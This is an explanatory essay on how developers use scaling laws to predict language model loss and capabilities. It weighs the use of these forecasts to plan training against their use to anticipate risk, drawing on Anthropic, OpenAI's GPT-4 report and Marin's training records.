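# Predicting training loss and capabilities: one method for forecasting AI risk and planning training

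## What is predicted, and the two uses of the prediction

Scaling-law prediction estimates how a large AI model will perform before it is fully trained. A developer trains a series of small models, plots each one's performance against the resources used to train it, fits a curve through the points, and extends the curve to the size of the model it plans to build. The method developed alongside large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because a single training run can cost many millions of dollars and is too big to repeat with different settings. Companies use it to decide what to build. Some have also presented it as a safety tool, reasoning that a developer who can predict a model's capabilities can prepare for the dangerous ones.

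### Loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm works through a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next.

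Loss is the average error that remains. For one token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0 on that token. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; at one tenth, it is 2.30. Suppose a small model and a large one both have to predict the words "the kettle on", one token each:

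| Token that came next | Small model: probability | Small model: loss | Large model: probability | Large model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| kettle | 1/8 | 2.08 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| on | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Average loss | | 1.39 | | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | | 4.0 | | 2.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it carries the same information in a different unit. The small model's perplexity of 4 means that it was, on average, as unsure as somebody guessing among four equally likely tokens. ("Log-perplexity", which also turns up in developers' reports, is just the loss again.)

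Developers measure loss on text that they kept out of the training data, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports losses on a collection of OpenAI's own code. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a loss of 0.9 on code does not show the same predictive ability as a loss of 0.9 on novels.

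### Compute and the stages of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model half that size could train on twice as much text for the same total, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text.

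Learning to predict text is the first stage of training, which developers call pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to rewards for how well it did. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. He also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage.

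A loss prediction covers only the pretrained model. In 2023 that seemed to leave out little of what a model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning. A loss prediction leaves out much more now. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity.

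### The scaling law as a straight line

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in a regular way as model size, data and compute grow. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same percentage. If that percentage were ten (an invented figure), a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.70, then 2.43, then 2.19. These points form a flattening curve on an ordinary graph, but they lie on a straight line if the axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances stand for equal multiples. A scaling law is the formula for that line, which researchers can extend to predict the loss at higher compute. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes the purpose of a scaling law as predicting a target model's loss from models that are easier to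 train because they have fewer parameters or smaller training sets.

Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* describes the line as the middle of a longer curve, which starts at the level of random guessing and ends in a plateau at the irreducible loss. The plateau exists because several words could often reasonably come next in a text, and no amount of compute can determine which one the writer chose. Nobody knows exactly where the plateau lies. The review also reports research in which breaks in a trend were hard to predict from small-scale data, which is a problem for a method that works by extending trends.

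Model size, data and length of training also have to grow together. In the Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the whole reaction. If a developer enlarges the model without enough text to train it on, its loss will be higher than the trend line predicts.

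### Loss, average score and specific ability

Predicting a model's loss is different from predicting its specific abilities, though the two are easily confused. Predicting its average score falls between them. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text. An average score is a mean over many tasks, such as exam questions or programming exercises. A specific ability is one thing that a model can or cannot do, like adding three-digit numbers or finding a particular kind of flaw in software.

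Ganguli and colleagues use the phrase "smooth general capability scaling" for the first two together, meaning that loss improves predictably with scale and that lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks, on average. They add that this does not imply smooth progress on any single task. Their best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

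A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its ability to do arithmetic improves suddenly. Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might have to write. They compare it to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Suppose that one token in a million of the held-out text is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 0.01 to giving them 0.99. It has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.000005, which is too small to see on a graph.

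Averages can also hide changes that cancel each other out. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that during training, loss over the whole body of text fell smoothly while loss on individual passages suddenly rose or dropped.

Part of a jump can also come from the way people score the test. A sum is right only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently of the others. As its accuracy per digit rises from 21% to 43% to 93%, the share of whole answers it gets right rises from 1% to 8% to 80%. This is roughly the GPT-3 pattern, although the independence is a simplification and the real sums sometimes have four digits. A forecaster might track per-digit accuracy instead, because it rises more gradually. But the model's practical effects depend on whether it completes the whole task, such as getting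 a sum right or carrying out a successful attack on a computer system.

The evidence for jumps also has limits. Ganguli and colleagues also cite Gopher, a DeepMind model that scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Those sizes are nearly fifty times apart, so we cannot tell from the figures how sudden the change was. The exam covers 57 subjects, so its score is an average, and evidently average scores do not always rise gradually either. The researchers had only an impression of how common jumps are, which was that they occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. Not every harmful change is abrupt, since they found that the toxicity of model output rose smoothly with size.

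By 2026, researchers still could not fully predict a model's abilities from its loss. On OpenAI's code dataset, GPT-4's loss was only about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's (about 0.91 versus 0.99). But on a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss continues to fall, but writes, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be".

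### The planning use and the safety use

One use of a prediction is to plan training. A developer must decide whether a run is worth starting, what budget to set, and how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

Kaplan and colleagues used their curves for planning in 2020, concluding that developers should train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. Such advice depends on how well the curves are fitted. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys the field and finds that studies disagree about the best ratio of data to model size, and that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can each change the answer. Developers still rely on scaling laws for crucial decisions.

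Ganguli and colleagues also list more everyday applications. A developer can check whether a new technique still helps at large scale, or notice that a large model is performing worse than predicted and look for a bug. But their main claim is that prediction "de-risks" the investment. If a company knows a model's cost in advance and some valuable result improves smoothly with the loss, it can work out its return before spending anything. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), makes the same point about teams that have to propose very expensive projects to their managers.

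A forecast can also show a company, at little cost, that a larger language model is the wrong way to build a product such as a film recommender. In one small experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of increasing size to predict how people would rate films. The error fell steadily from 1.06 to 0.94, but the best specialised systems had an error of 0.82. The researchers extended the trend and calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match those systems, more than 4,000 times as many as GPT-3.

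Developers can use the prediction for safety, to foresee harm and decide on tests, safeguards or delay. Suppose a developer expects its next model to be good at breaking into computer networks. While the model is still in training, the developer can write tests for that ability and find experts to run them. It can also prepare monitoring or access restrictions for the release, or delay the release or the training run itself. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that having some idea of a model's capabilities in advance could improve decisions about "alignment, safety, and deployment". The same short section describes how predictable scaling helped the company build GPT-4.

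A company can mostly rely on average performance to judge whether a larger model will be profitable, because it sells the model to many people for many purposes. To judge whether the model could help somebody attack a hospital, the company needs to predict that specific ability, and the method is worst at predicting specific abilities. Somebody also has to think of the ability beforehand, because a capability prediction is a prediction of a score on some test. Ganguli and colleagues found that a general-purpose language model could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend with 63% accuracy, close to the 66% of a risk score used in American courts. They thought no language model should do this job, and they knew about the ability only because they had looked for it.

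Some safety decisions need less detail, though. A forecast that the next model will be much stronger overall is enough reason to have the testers ready. It may even be enough to justify a limit on development, which Pachocki proposes.

Some decisions belong to both uses. Whether to start a run and whether to delay it are decisions about the same run, and the same curve may inform both. A central question is therefore whether developers can predict danger without also getting better at planning training. If they can't, a better forecast of danger is also a better reason to invest in the dangerous system. Ganguli and colleagues thought in 2022 that predictability at the general level was already driving rapid development, while unpredictability in the specifics made the consequences hard to anticipate. On this account, developers could already use predictions to plan training, but could not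 yet use them for much of the safety work.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. Developers' documents record what they wanted the predictions for, or at least what they were willing to say in public. Training experiments test how well small runs can predict a large model's loss and scores. Outsiders can make forecasts from existing models without training anything, so these forecasts may come closest to a standalone safety use. Safety policies show which decisions companies have tied to compute or predicted ability.

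The newest sources are published loss records, and there are few of them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve ten days later. The other sources are arguments, chiefly about who should hold a forecast and whether one precise enough to warn of a danger could be too vague to plan with.

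## What developers have said the predictions are for

In research papers, technical reports and public statements, developers have explained why they make these predictions. These documents are good evidence of the purposes a company was willing to put in writing, but much weaker evidence of its motives, because it writes for customers, investors, regulators and possible recruits, who don't all want to hear the same reason. The documents also don't show whether anybody at the company ever used a prediction to make a decision in the way described, and they may leave out uses that were routine internally.

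When people who present themselves as cautious write that a curve helped to justify a bigger model, the statement deserves extra weight, because they probably didn't make it up to look careful. Promises are useful too, because outsiders can check later whether the company kept them.

### From scaling laws to GPT-3

Several of Anthropic's founders worked on scaling laws at OpenAI before starting the company. In Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, they recall noticing in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. They guessed that the total amount of compute used in training might matter more than anything else. When they plotted it, they saw that the compute going into the largest models was growing tenfold each year, doubling seven times faster than Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2019 they made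 the idea precise by developing scaling laws, which helped them justify training GPT-3.

In this account, the prediction came before the big investment. The account is retrospective, and people tend to tidy up their own history. The founders also write that the results justified GPT-3 only "in part", so there may have been other reasons. Still, they did the work themselves, and they describe using the predictions for planning.

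Anthropic has also used scaling laws to warn about future models. It suggested that the compute used to train the largest models might grow about 1,000-fold over five years, and reasoned that if scaling laws held, the jump in capability would be significantly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This general warning gives people a reason to hurry with safety research, but it doesn't identify any particular danger.

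Hao (2020) spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The Issawiki page *Hardware-driven vs software-driven progress* quotes a passage, probably from this article, about a team called Foresight. The team ran experiments to see how far it could push AI capabilities by training existing algorithms with more and more data and compute. The leadership believed the results confirmed its "all-in, compute-driven strategy".

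In this passage, the Foresight team's job was to find out how much further the company could go, although its name suggests watching for trouble. The two sentences don't rule out that people at OpenAI were also thinking about harm, but they give a glimpse of how the leadership read the results, which company documents rarely do.

Hao also wrote that competitiveness and pressure for funding had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of openness, and that the company was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy". Such a company might want to guard scaling results, since a rival who knows that bigger models reliably do better can skip many experiments. In the forum discussion *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one commenter agreed with Rao Kambhampati, a former president of a leading society of AI researchers, that Hao's article had the tone of a hit piece without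 a revelation to justify it. Another thought its main criticisms, about openness and hype, were fairly reasonable.

The opinion essay *Is OpenAI OK?* credits OpenAI's early success to a group that included Kaplan, Amodei and other members of its safety team. With far fewer resources than DeepMind or Google Brain, they bet on scaling laws just as these began to work. The essay also repeats a common complaint that safety research has often ended up improving capabilities, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful.

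### Predictability as a reason to invest

Five of the ten researchers who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022). In the 2020 paper they gave advice on how to train large models. By 2022 they were at Anthropic and writing partly for policymakers, and they tried to explain why so many organisations were going to build these models and why this might go badly.

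Some developers have argued that predictable loss makes investing in a large model less risky. They say training stops being "artisanal trial-and-error" and becomes more like engineering, so a large model is easier to defend inside a big institution than a speculative research project would be.

This reasoning works even if a company doesn't know which products will succeed. Ganguli and colleagues point out that nobody can say in advance which search queries a better model will improve or which applications will fail. The company earns its return on the average over all of them.

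But harm often depends on specifics that are hard to predict. A model's abilities can jump suddenly, people can give a general-purpose model any input they like, and its answers vary even when the input stays the same. A developer may therefore have strong reasons to build and release a model while knowing little about the harm it could do. Ganguli and colleagues say these reasons include money, scientific curiosity and prestige, since a large model advertises the institution that built it and helps it recruit.

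On this argument, prediction is a cause of investment. The evidence is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of prediction from other causes. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organisations in several countries began announcing language models of similar size in quick succession. Ganguli and colleagues list nine, from developers including Google, Baidu, Huawei and the South Korean company Naver, and infer that the economic incentives to build such models and the prestige incentives to announce them were quite strong. But GPT-3's results were impressive in themselves, so competitors might have copied it without looking at a scaling law.

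A scaling curve can make an investment easier to justify, but someone still has to believe the curve and spend the money. *Is OpenAI OK?* points out that Baidu's researchers published the first scaling-law paper of the modern kind. Yet Baidu built a model of GPT-3's size only after OpenAI had.

### A warning about the limits of prediction

Ganguli and colleagues gave reason to doubt that scaling laws could warn of dangerous abilities, rather than proposing them for that purpose. In their example of three-digit addition, the versions of GPT-3 below 6 billion parameters scored near zero. Someone extrapolating from those versions alone would have predicted that the largest model couldn't add, but it got 80% of the sums right.

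They found a milder version of the problem in a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

These examples led to a warning that findings about harms in smaller models may not apply to larger ones, because some harmful abilities may not exist at the smaller size. Many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale, so a developer that works only with small models will find them harder to explore.

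Even a good forecast of what a model can do may not predict how people will use it. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. Customers can also train a model further on their own data, which adds to its abilities after the developer has made and checked the forecast.

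The safeguards Ganguli and colleagues proposed mostly involve examining models that already exist. They recommended better "red teaming", in which people attack a model to find its faults before release, better tools for evaluating models, and new forms of oversight in which governments monitor the abilities of systems already in use. They also wanted academics to have more computing power, since the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade and industry was running a growing share of them. Outsiders who can't train a large model have to rely on the developer to learn whether its forecast for one was accurate.

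In their last recommendation, they raised prediction as an open research question. They asked how often sudden jumps in capability occur, on what kinds of task and why, and whether any "leading indicators" show that one is about to happen. They thought the answers might be especially important for safety, and suggested a systematic study of jumps across many tasks and research into the computations inside a model. So in 2022, some of the people who had developed the forecasting method thought that a way to warn of dangerous jumps still had to be invented.

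### The five uses in the appendix

The paper's appendix gives a more practical account of the method, listing five ways developers may use scaling laws. It draws on an analysis by Dawn Drain, one of the Anthropic researchers. The table sorts the five by planning and safety use.

| What the developer does | Purpose given in the appendix | Which use it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the lowest loss that a fixed compute budget can buy | Forecasting costs and allocating resources | Planning |
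| Judges whether a larger scale might unlock abilities that small models lack | Forecasting AI progress and tackling more ambitious problems | Planning as described, but possibly safety too |
| Tests whether improvements other than scale still help larger models | Deciding how developers should spend their time | Planning |
| Checks that a bigger model does better than a smaller one | Finding bugs that matter only at scale | Planning |
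| Compares models of different sizes after allowing for scale | Working out how much of a difference in accuracy is due to size alone | Planning as described, but possibly safety too |

None of the five uses has safety as its stated purpose. This is striking in a paper about harm, though the researchers say they are outlining only some of the uses. They also write about what developers "may" do, so the list doesn't record what any company did.

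A developer could easily use forecasts of new abilities to prepare safety tests and safeguards, but the appendix mentions only the ambition. The developer also cautiously infers only that scale "may have the potential" to unlock something. A firmer claim would be hard to reconcile with the paper's main argument.

The comparison between models may also be relevant to safety, though less obviously. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of a better method that improves a model as much as making it 10% larger would. A developer can then choose the cheaper option. A regulator could use the comparison to notice that a model is more advanced than its size suggests.

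Debugging seems to be purely an engineering purpose. Problems with numerical precision, poor data or faulty hardware often get worse as models grow, and finding them saves the developer money and improves the model.

### A spending forecast for film recommendations

Ganguli and colleagues illustrate the economic argument with their experiment on film ratings. They used a public dataset of a million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 6,000 people had given to about 4,000 films. They set aside 10,000 ratings as a test. For each one, they gave a language model the person's age, gender and occupation, along with up to 500 of the person's other ratings, and asked it to continue a sentence stating how the person would rate the film.

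The model assigned a probability to each rating from one to five stars, and the researchers took the weighted average as its prediction. For example, if it gave four and five stars a 50% probability each, its prediction was 4.5. The researchers then measured the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings, using a formula that penalises large misses more heavily.

Random guessing gives an error of 1.91 stars. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gives 0.98. The smallest language model did worse than that, with an error of 1.06, but the largest did slightly better, with 0.94. This was a surprisingly good result for a system that was not designed for the task and had about a hundredth as much of the ratings data as the best specialised system.

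The specialised system still had a clear lead, and the forecast that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to catch up is a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the paper's other experiments had 52 billion parameters, so if the researchers used the same one here, they were extrapolating to a model about 15,000 times larger. The exact number deserves little trust, and the researchers themselves found it hard to believe.

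The forecast is useful even if it is imprecise, because the decision doesn't depend on the exact number. If the true figure were ten times lower, the model would still have been about 450 times the size of GPT-3 and a very poor way to recommend films. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models for this for several years. They also said that better algorithms could shift the curve, and that a similar experiment with a model trained specifically on ratings might have justified the spending.

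They could also have used the same technique to predict harm. Their experiment on predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend measured bias by comparing how often a model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black and white defendants. When the description included race, the largest model made this mistake 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for the risk score used by American courts. The models' ratio rose smoothly with size above about 12 billion parameters, much as toxicity did.

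Ganguli and colleagues presented the bias and toxicity results as examples of harm that developers might fail to anticipate. A researcher could have extended either trend to predict how biased or toxic a much larger model would be, but Ganguli and colleagues extended only the trend for film ratings. That forecast was about whether to spend money, even though they wrote the paper to warn policymakers.

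### OpenAI's reasons in the GPT-4 report

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both planning training and forecasting risk as reasons for making predictions, and put planning first. A large part of the project was building a training system that behaves predictably as models grow. The "primary reason" was that OpenAI couldn't do much tuning on a training run as large as GPT-4's.

Tuning means trying out different settings, such as how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step, and keeping the ones that work. This would be too expensive to do with the largest model, so a developer has to find good settings in small runs and trust that they will carry over. The developer can check this by comparing the large model's final loss with the loss predicted from the small runs. If the two are close, the system has probably worked as intended. OpenAI wrote that it tested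 its predictions against the final run to increase confidence in its training.

OpenAI gave the safety reason when it turned from predicting loss to predicting a score on programming problems. There it mentioned decisions about alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), safety and deployment. It also said it considered accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety. This was a stronger claim for the method than Ganguli and colleagues had made a year earlier. OpenAI had a successful forecast to support it, but conceded that certain capabilities remained hard to predict.

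OpenAI's section on prediction gives no example of a forecast changing a safety decision, though it's reasonable to believe that OpenAI cared about using forecasts for safety. The programming test measures whether a model can write short Python functions, an ability that is commercially valuable and not particularly dangerous. OpenAI could show that it had predicted this ability, but it could only hope to do the same for a harmful one.

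Using the predictions for safety also depended on engineering. OpenAI credited its predictions to improvements that made training behave consistently from small models to large ones. A developer that wanted the forecasts only as a warning would have had to do much of the same work, and would have ended up with a better system for training large models.

OpenAI withheld information behind its predictions. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, without saying how much each reason counted, and disclosed nothing further about GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The company planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

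Its prediction graphs reflect this choice. The horizontal axis shows each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader can see that the forecast was accurate but can't work out how many operations the training took or what it would cost to match. This separates the two uses to some extent for outsiders, who get evidence that prediction works but can't use it to budget for a rival model, while OpenAI could do both.

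### The plan to register predictions

OpenAI's most concrete commitment was to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", which it hoped would become a common goal in the field. A developer that writes down a forecast before it knows the result can't quietly change it afterwards, or mention only the forecasts that were right. If a forecast is badly wrong, the developer learns that its method doesn't work for that ability, which may be more useful for safety than a correct forecast.

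The plan went further than what OpenAI had done for GPT-4. The company predicted the loss shortly after the training run started, and registered its predictions for the programming test before the run finished. It says it used no results from the run in either case, so the late dates don't make the forecasts unfair. But the registered forecasts came too late to inform the decision to begin the run. A prediction registered before training begins could give a company grounds to delay the run, or at least to have safeguards ready before it starts.

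But OpenAI didn't say which capabilities it would cover, where it would register the predictions, or who would be able to read them. Forecasts about cyberattacks or biological weapons would do much more for safety than a list of exam scores. A private register would let the company check its own methods, but other people could hold it to its forecasts only if they could see them and be sure when it made them.

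Publishing a forecast before training would also put OpenAI, which Hao had described only a few years earlier as intensely competitive and secretive, at a commercial disadvantage. It would show competitors what the company expected to gain from its next large run, and might encourage them to start similar runs. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by giving each forecast to an outside body and publishing it after releasing the model, but the plan in its report did not include this.

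## Small training runs that predict the loss of a large one

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a formula with three constants to the results of a series of small training runs. Other developers have since made such forecasts in public. One is Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, whose full-time engineers now work for a non-profit called Open Athena. Marin publishes its code, data and training logs, along with advance forecasts for its biggest runs. OpenAI's forecast is better known, but Marin's records show in much more detail how people make these predictions and where they can go wrong.

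### Fitting the curve

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer fixes a recipe, which includes the design of the network, the mix of training text, the training algorithm, and rules for adjusting the settings as models grow.
2. It trains small models by this recipe, using amounts of compute that span several orders of magnitude, and measures their final loss on the same held-out text.
3. It fits a formula to the results.
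4. It enters the large run's compute into the formula and records the predicted loss.
5. It trains the large model and compares the actual loss with the prediction.

For GPT-4, OpenAI used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with compute C. The constant c is the irreducible loss. The rest of the loss, aC^b, is the part that a developer can reduce by spending more compute. The exponent b is negative, so this part shrinks as C grows. If b is −0.05, for example, ten times as much compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%.

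When the scaling law includes an irreducible loss c, it is a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the developer subtracts c from the loss: log(L − c) = log a + b log C, where b is the slope. The developer doesn't know c in advance, so they have to estimate a, b and c together from small models whose losses are still well above c.

A hundred small runs, each using a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, would add only 1% to its cost. But developers run so many experiments that the total can be large. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model.

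### Keeping the recipe consistent

Extending the curve makes sense only if the large model differs from the small ones in scale alone. This is hard to arrange because a developer can't enlarge a model and leave its other settings, called hyperparameters, unchanged. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step. A learning rate that suits a small model may make a large one unstable. The curve will be wrong if the developer tunes the small models badly, and if it tunes only the large model badly, that model's loss will end up above the curve.

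Developers call carrying good settings over from small runs to a large one hyperparameter transfer, and they have two main ways to do it. Some define the settings so that the best values stay the same at every size. Others find the best values at several sizes and fit a scaling law to them. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains that Marin took the second approach for its largest model. Under Marin's formula, training on ten times as much text lowers the learning rate by about 55% if nothing else changes.

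Lourie and colleagues tested how much hyperparameter tuning affects these predictions. They fitted curves to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters, and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no curve was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 they could see the curve but it extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate curve only with 256 combinations.

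They also found that small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Insufficient tuning may therefore explain why scaling laws from models below about 100 million parameters have been unreliable, as Li and colleagues reported in their survey. Still, a model with 268 million parameters is tiny by commercial standards, so these experiments can't show that runs this small would predict the loss of a commercial one.

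Some problems also don't appear in short runs. Dial found that without a particular stabilising term, the loss blew up in models that had trained on far more text than is usual for their size. A developer whose small runs all used the usual amount of text would have missed this. A recipe can also look healthy when it is close to failing. In another test, Dial raised the learning rate of one part of a small network by 20%, and the largest spike in the training signal went from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. With a learning rate 40% above the original, the largest spike was about 700 times the median.

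Marin had learned this in 2025 while training a model with 32 billion parameters, for which it reused most of the recipe that had worked at 8 billion. This mostly worked, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, admits that the team had more or less guessed the hyperparameters. It had to change the design of the network in the middle of training. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that after a brief bump, the spikes disappeared and the loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens.

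### GPT-4's loss forecast

OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, a large body of text that was not in GPT-4's training data. It chose loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures when models differ widely in compute. It trained the small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, fitted the formula to their losses, and found that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". It showed the match on a graph but gave no percentage error.

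The small models OpenAI extrapolated from probably each used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI wrote that they used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4", which literally means that none used less than a ten-thousandth and some could have used more. But it used the same construction for its programming forecast, with a figure of 1,000, and the report's abstract put the small models' compute at "no more than 1/1,000th" of GPT-4's. On either reading, this was a long extrapolation, over at least a thousandfold increase in compute.

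OpenAI made this forecast only after training had begun, so its report documents a test of the method rather than a decision to commit compute. OpenAI may well have used similar fits earlier to choose GPT-4's size and budget, since that is an obvious use for them, but it hasn't published any forecast that it used this way.

### Small errors in loss and large errors in cost

A close match in loss can be less impressive than it looks, as an invented example shows. Let C be compute as a fraction of the final run's, so the final run has C = 1. Suppose the true curve has c = 1.0, a = 0.3 and b = −0.05. For a small run with a millionth of the final compute, C^b is 10^0.3, or 1.995, so the loss is 0.3 × 1.995 + 1.0 = 1.599. A run with a ten-thousandth of the compute has a loss of 1.475, and the final run has a loss of 1.300.

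Suppose the developer has trained only those two small models and believes the irreducible loss is 1.2. A curve with c = 1.2, a = 0.132 and b = −0.080 also passes through both results.

| Compute, as a share of the final run | Loss if c = 1.0 | Loss if c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1.599 | 1.599 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 1.533 | 1.531 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.475 | 1.475 |
| One thousandth | 1.424 | 1.429 |
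| The final run | 1.300 | 1.332 |

The two forecasts for the final run differ by 0.032, or about 2.4%. But if c is really 1.2, the developer would need roughly 30 times as much compute to lower the loss from 1.332 to 1.300, because the curve is almost flat by this point. If the planned run costs $100 million and the cost rises in proportion to compute, reaching a loss of 1.300 would cost $100 million on one curve and about $3 billion on the other.

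Readers can use the same arithmetic to judge the accuracy figures that developers announce. On the curve with c = 1.0, a run whose final loss is 1% too high would need about 2.3 times as much compute to reach the target, and one whose loss is 0.2% too high would need about a fifth more. Real curves have different constants, but a forecast that is accurate to within 1% could easily leave the compute budget uncertain by a factor of two.

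A third small run would help, because a formula with three unknown constants needs at least three points. But at a hundred-thousandth of the final compute, the two curves would differ by only 0.002, and chance differences between runs might hide a gap that small. At a thousandth, they would differ by 0.005, but the run would take ten times the compute of the larger of the first two. This is why the largest of the small runs tend to be the most informative, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* also found. On the page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, readers can remove the largest of Marin's small runs from a fit and watch the predictions get worse until the fit fails.

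A developer could also leave out the irreducible loss and draw a straight line through the two small runs on logarithmic axes. The developer would then predict a final loss of 1.257, which is lower than either curve allows and probably lower than the large run would achieve.

Lourie and colleagues saw this weakness in real runs. They made several independent fits, each from 128 training runs at four model sizes up to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the fitted values of irreducible loss varied widely. They could extrapolate successfully by a factor of about ten, but they don't trust the curves much further, and they advise looking at several kinds of evidence rather than picking the model with the lowest predicted loss.

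Developers can attach a margin of error to a forecast, but the margin may also be wrong. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, uses simulated data to show that the standard confidence intervals are too narrow when forecasts extrapolate to more compute. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and either assumption may fail beyond the data. A company that trusts such an interval may greatly underestimate its risk. The paper notes that forecasts like these guide decisions costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

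### Dividing a budget between model size and text

The formula L(C) takes for granted that somebody has already decided how to divide the compute between a larger model and more text. To make that decision, developers use a formula that contains both. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised it in 2022 with a paper usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained:

L(N, D) = c + A/N^α + B/D^β

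Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and c is again the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to small runs.

Compute is approximately 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less text. The larger model reduces the size term by about α percent, and the reduction in text increases the data term by about β percent. The best split makes these two changes cancel out, so that α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. If α and β are equal, the model and the text should grow at the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should build a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. If every run uses the best split, the two-part formula reduces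 to L(C), with b equal to −αβ/(α + β).

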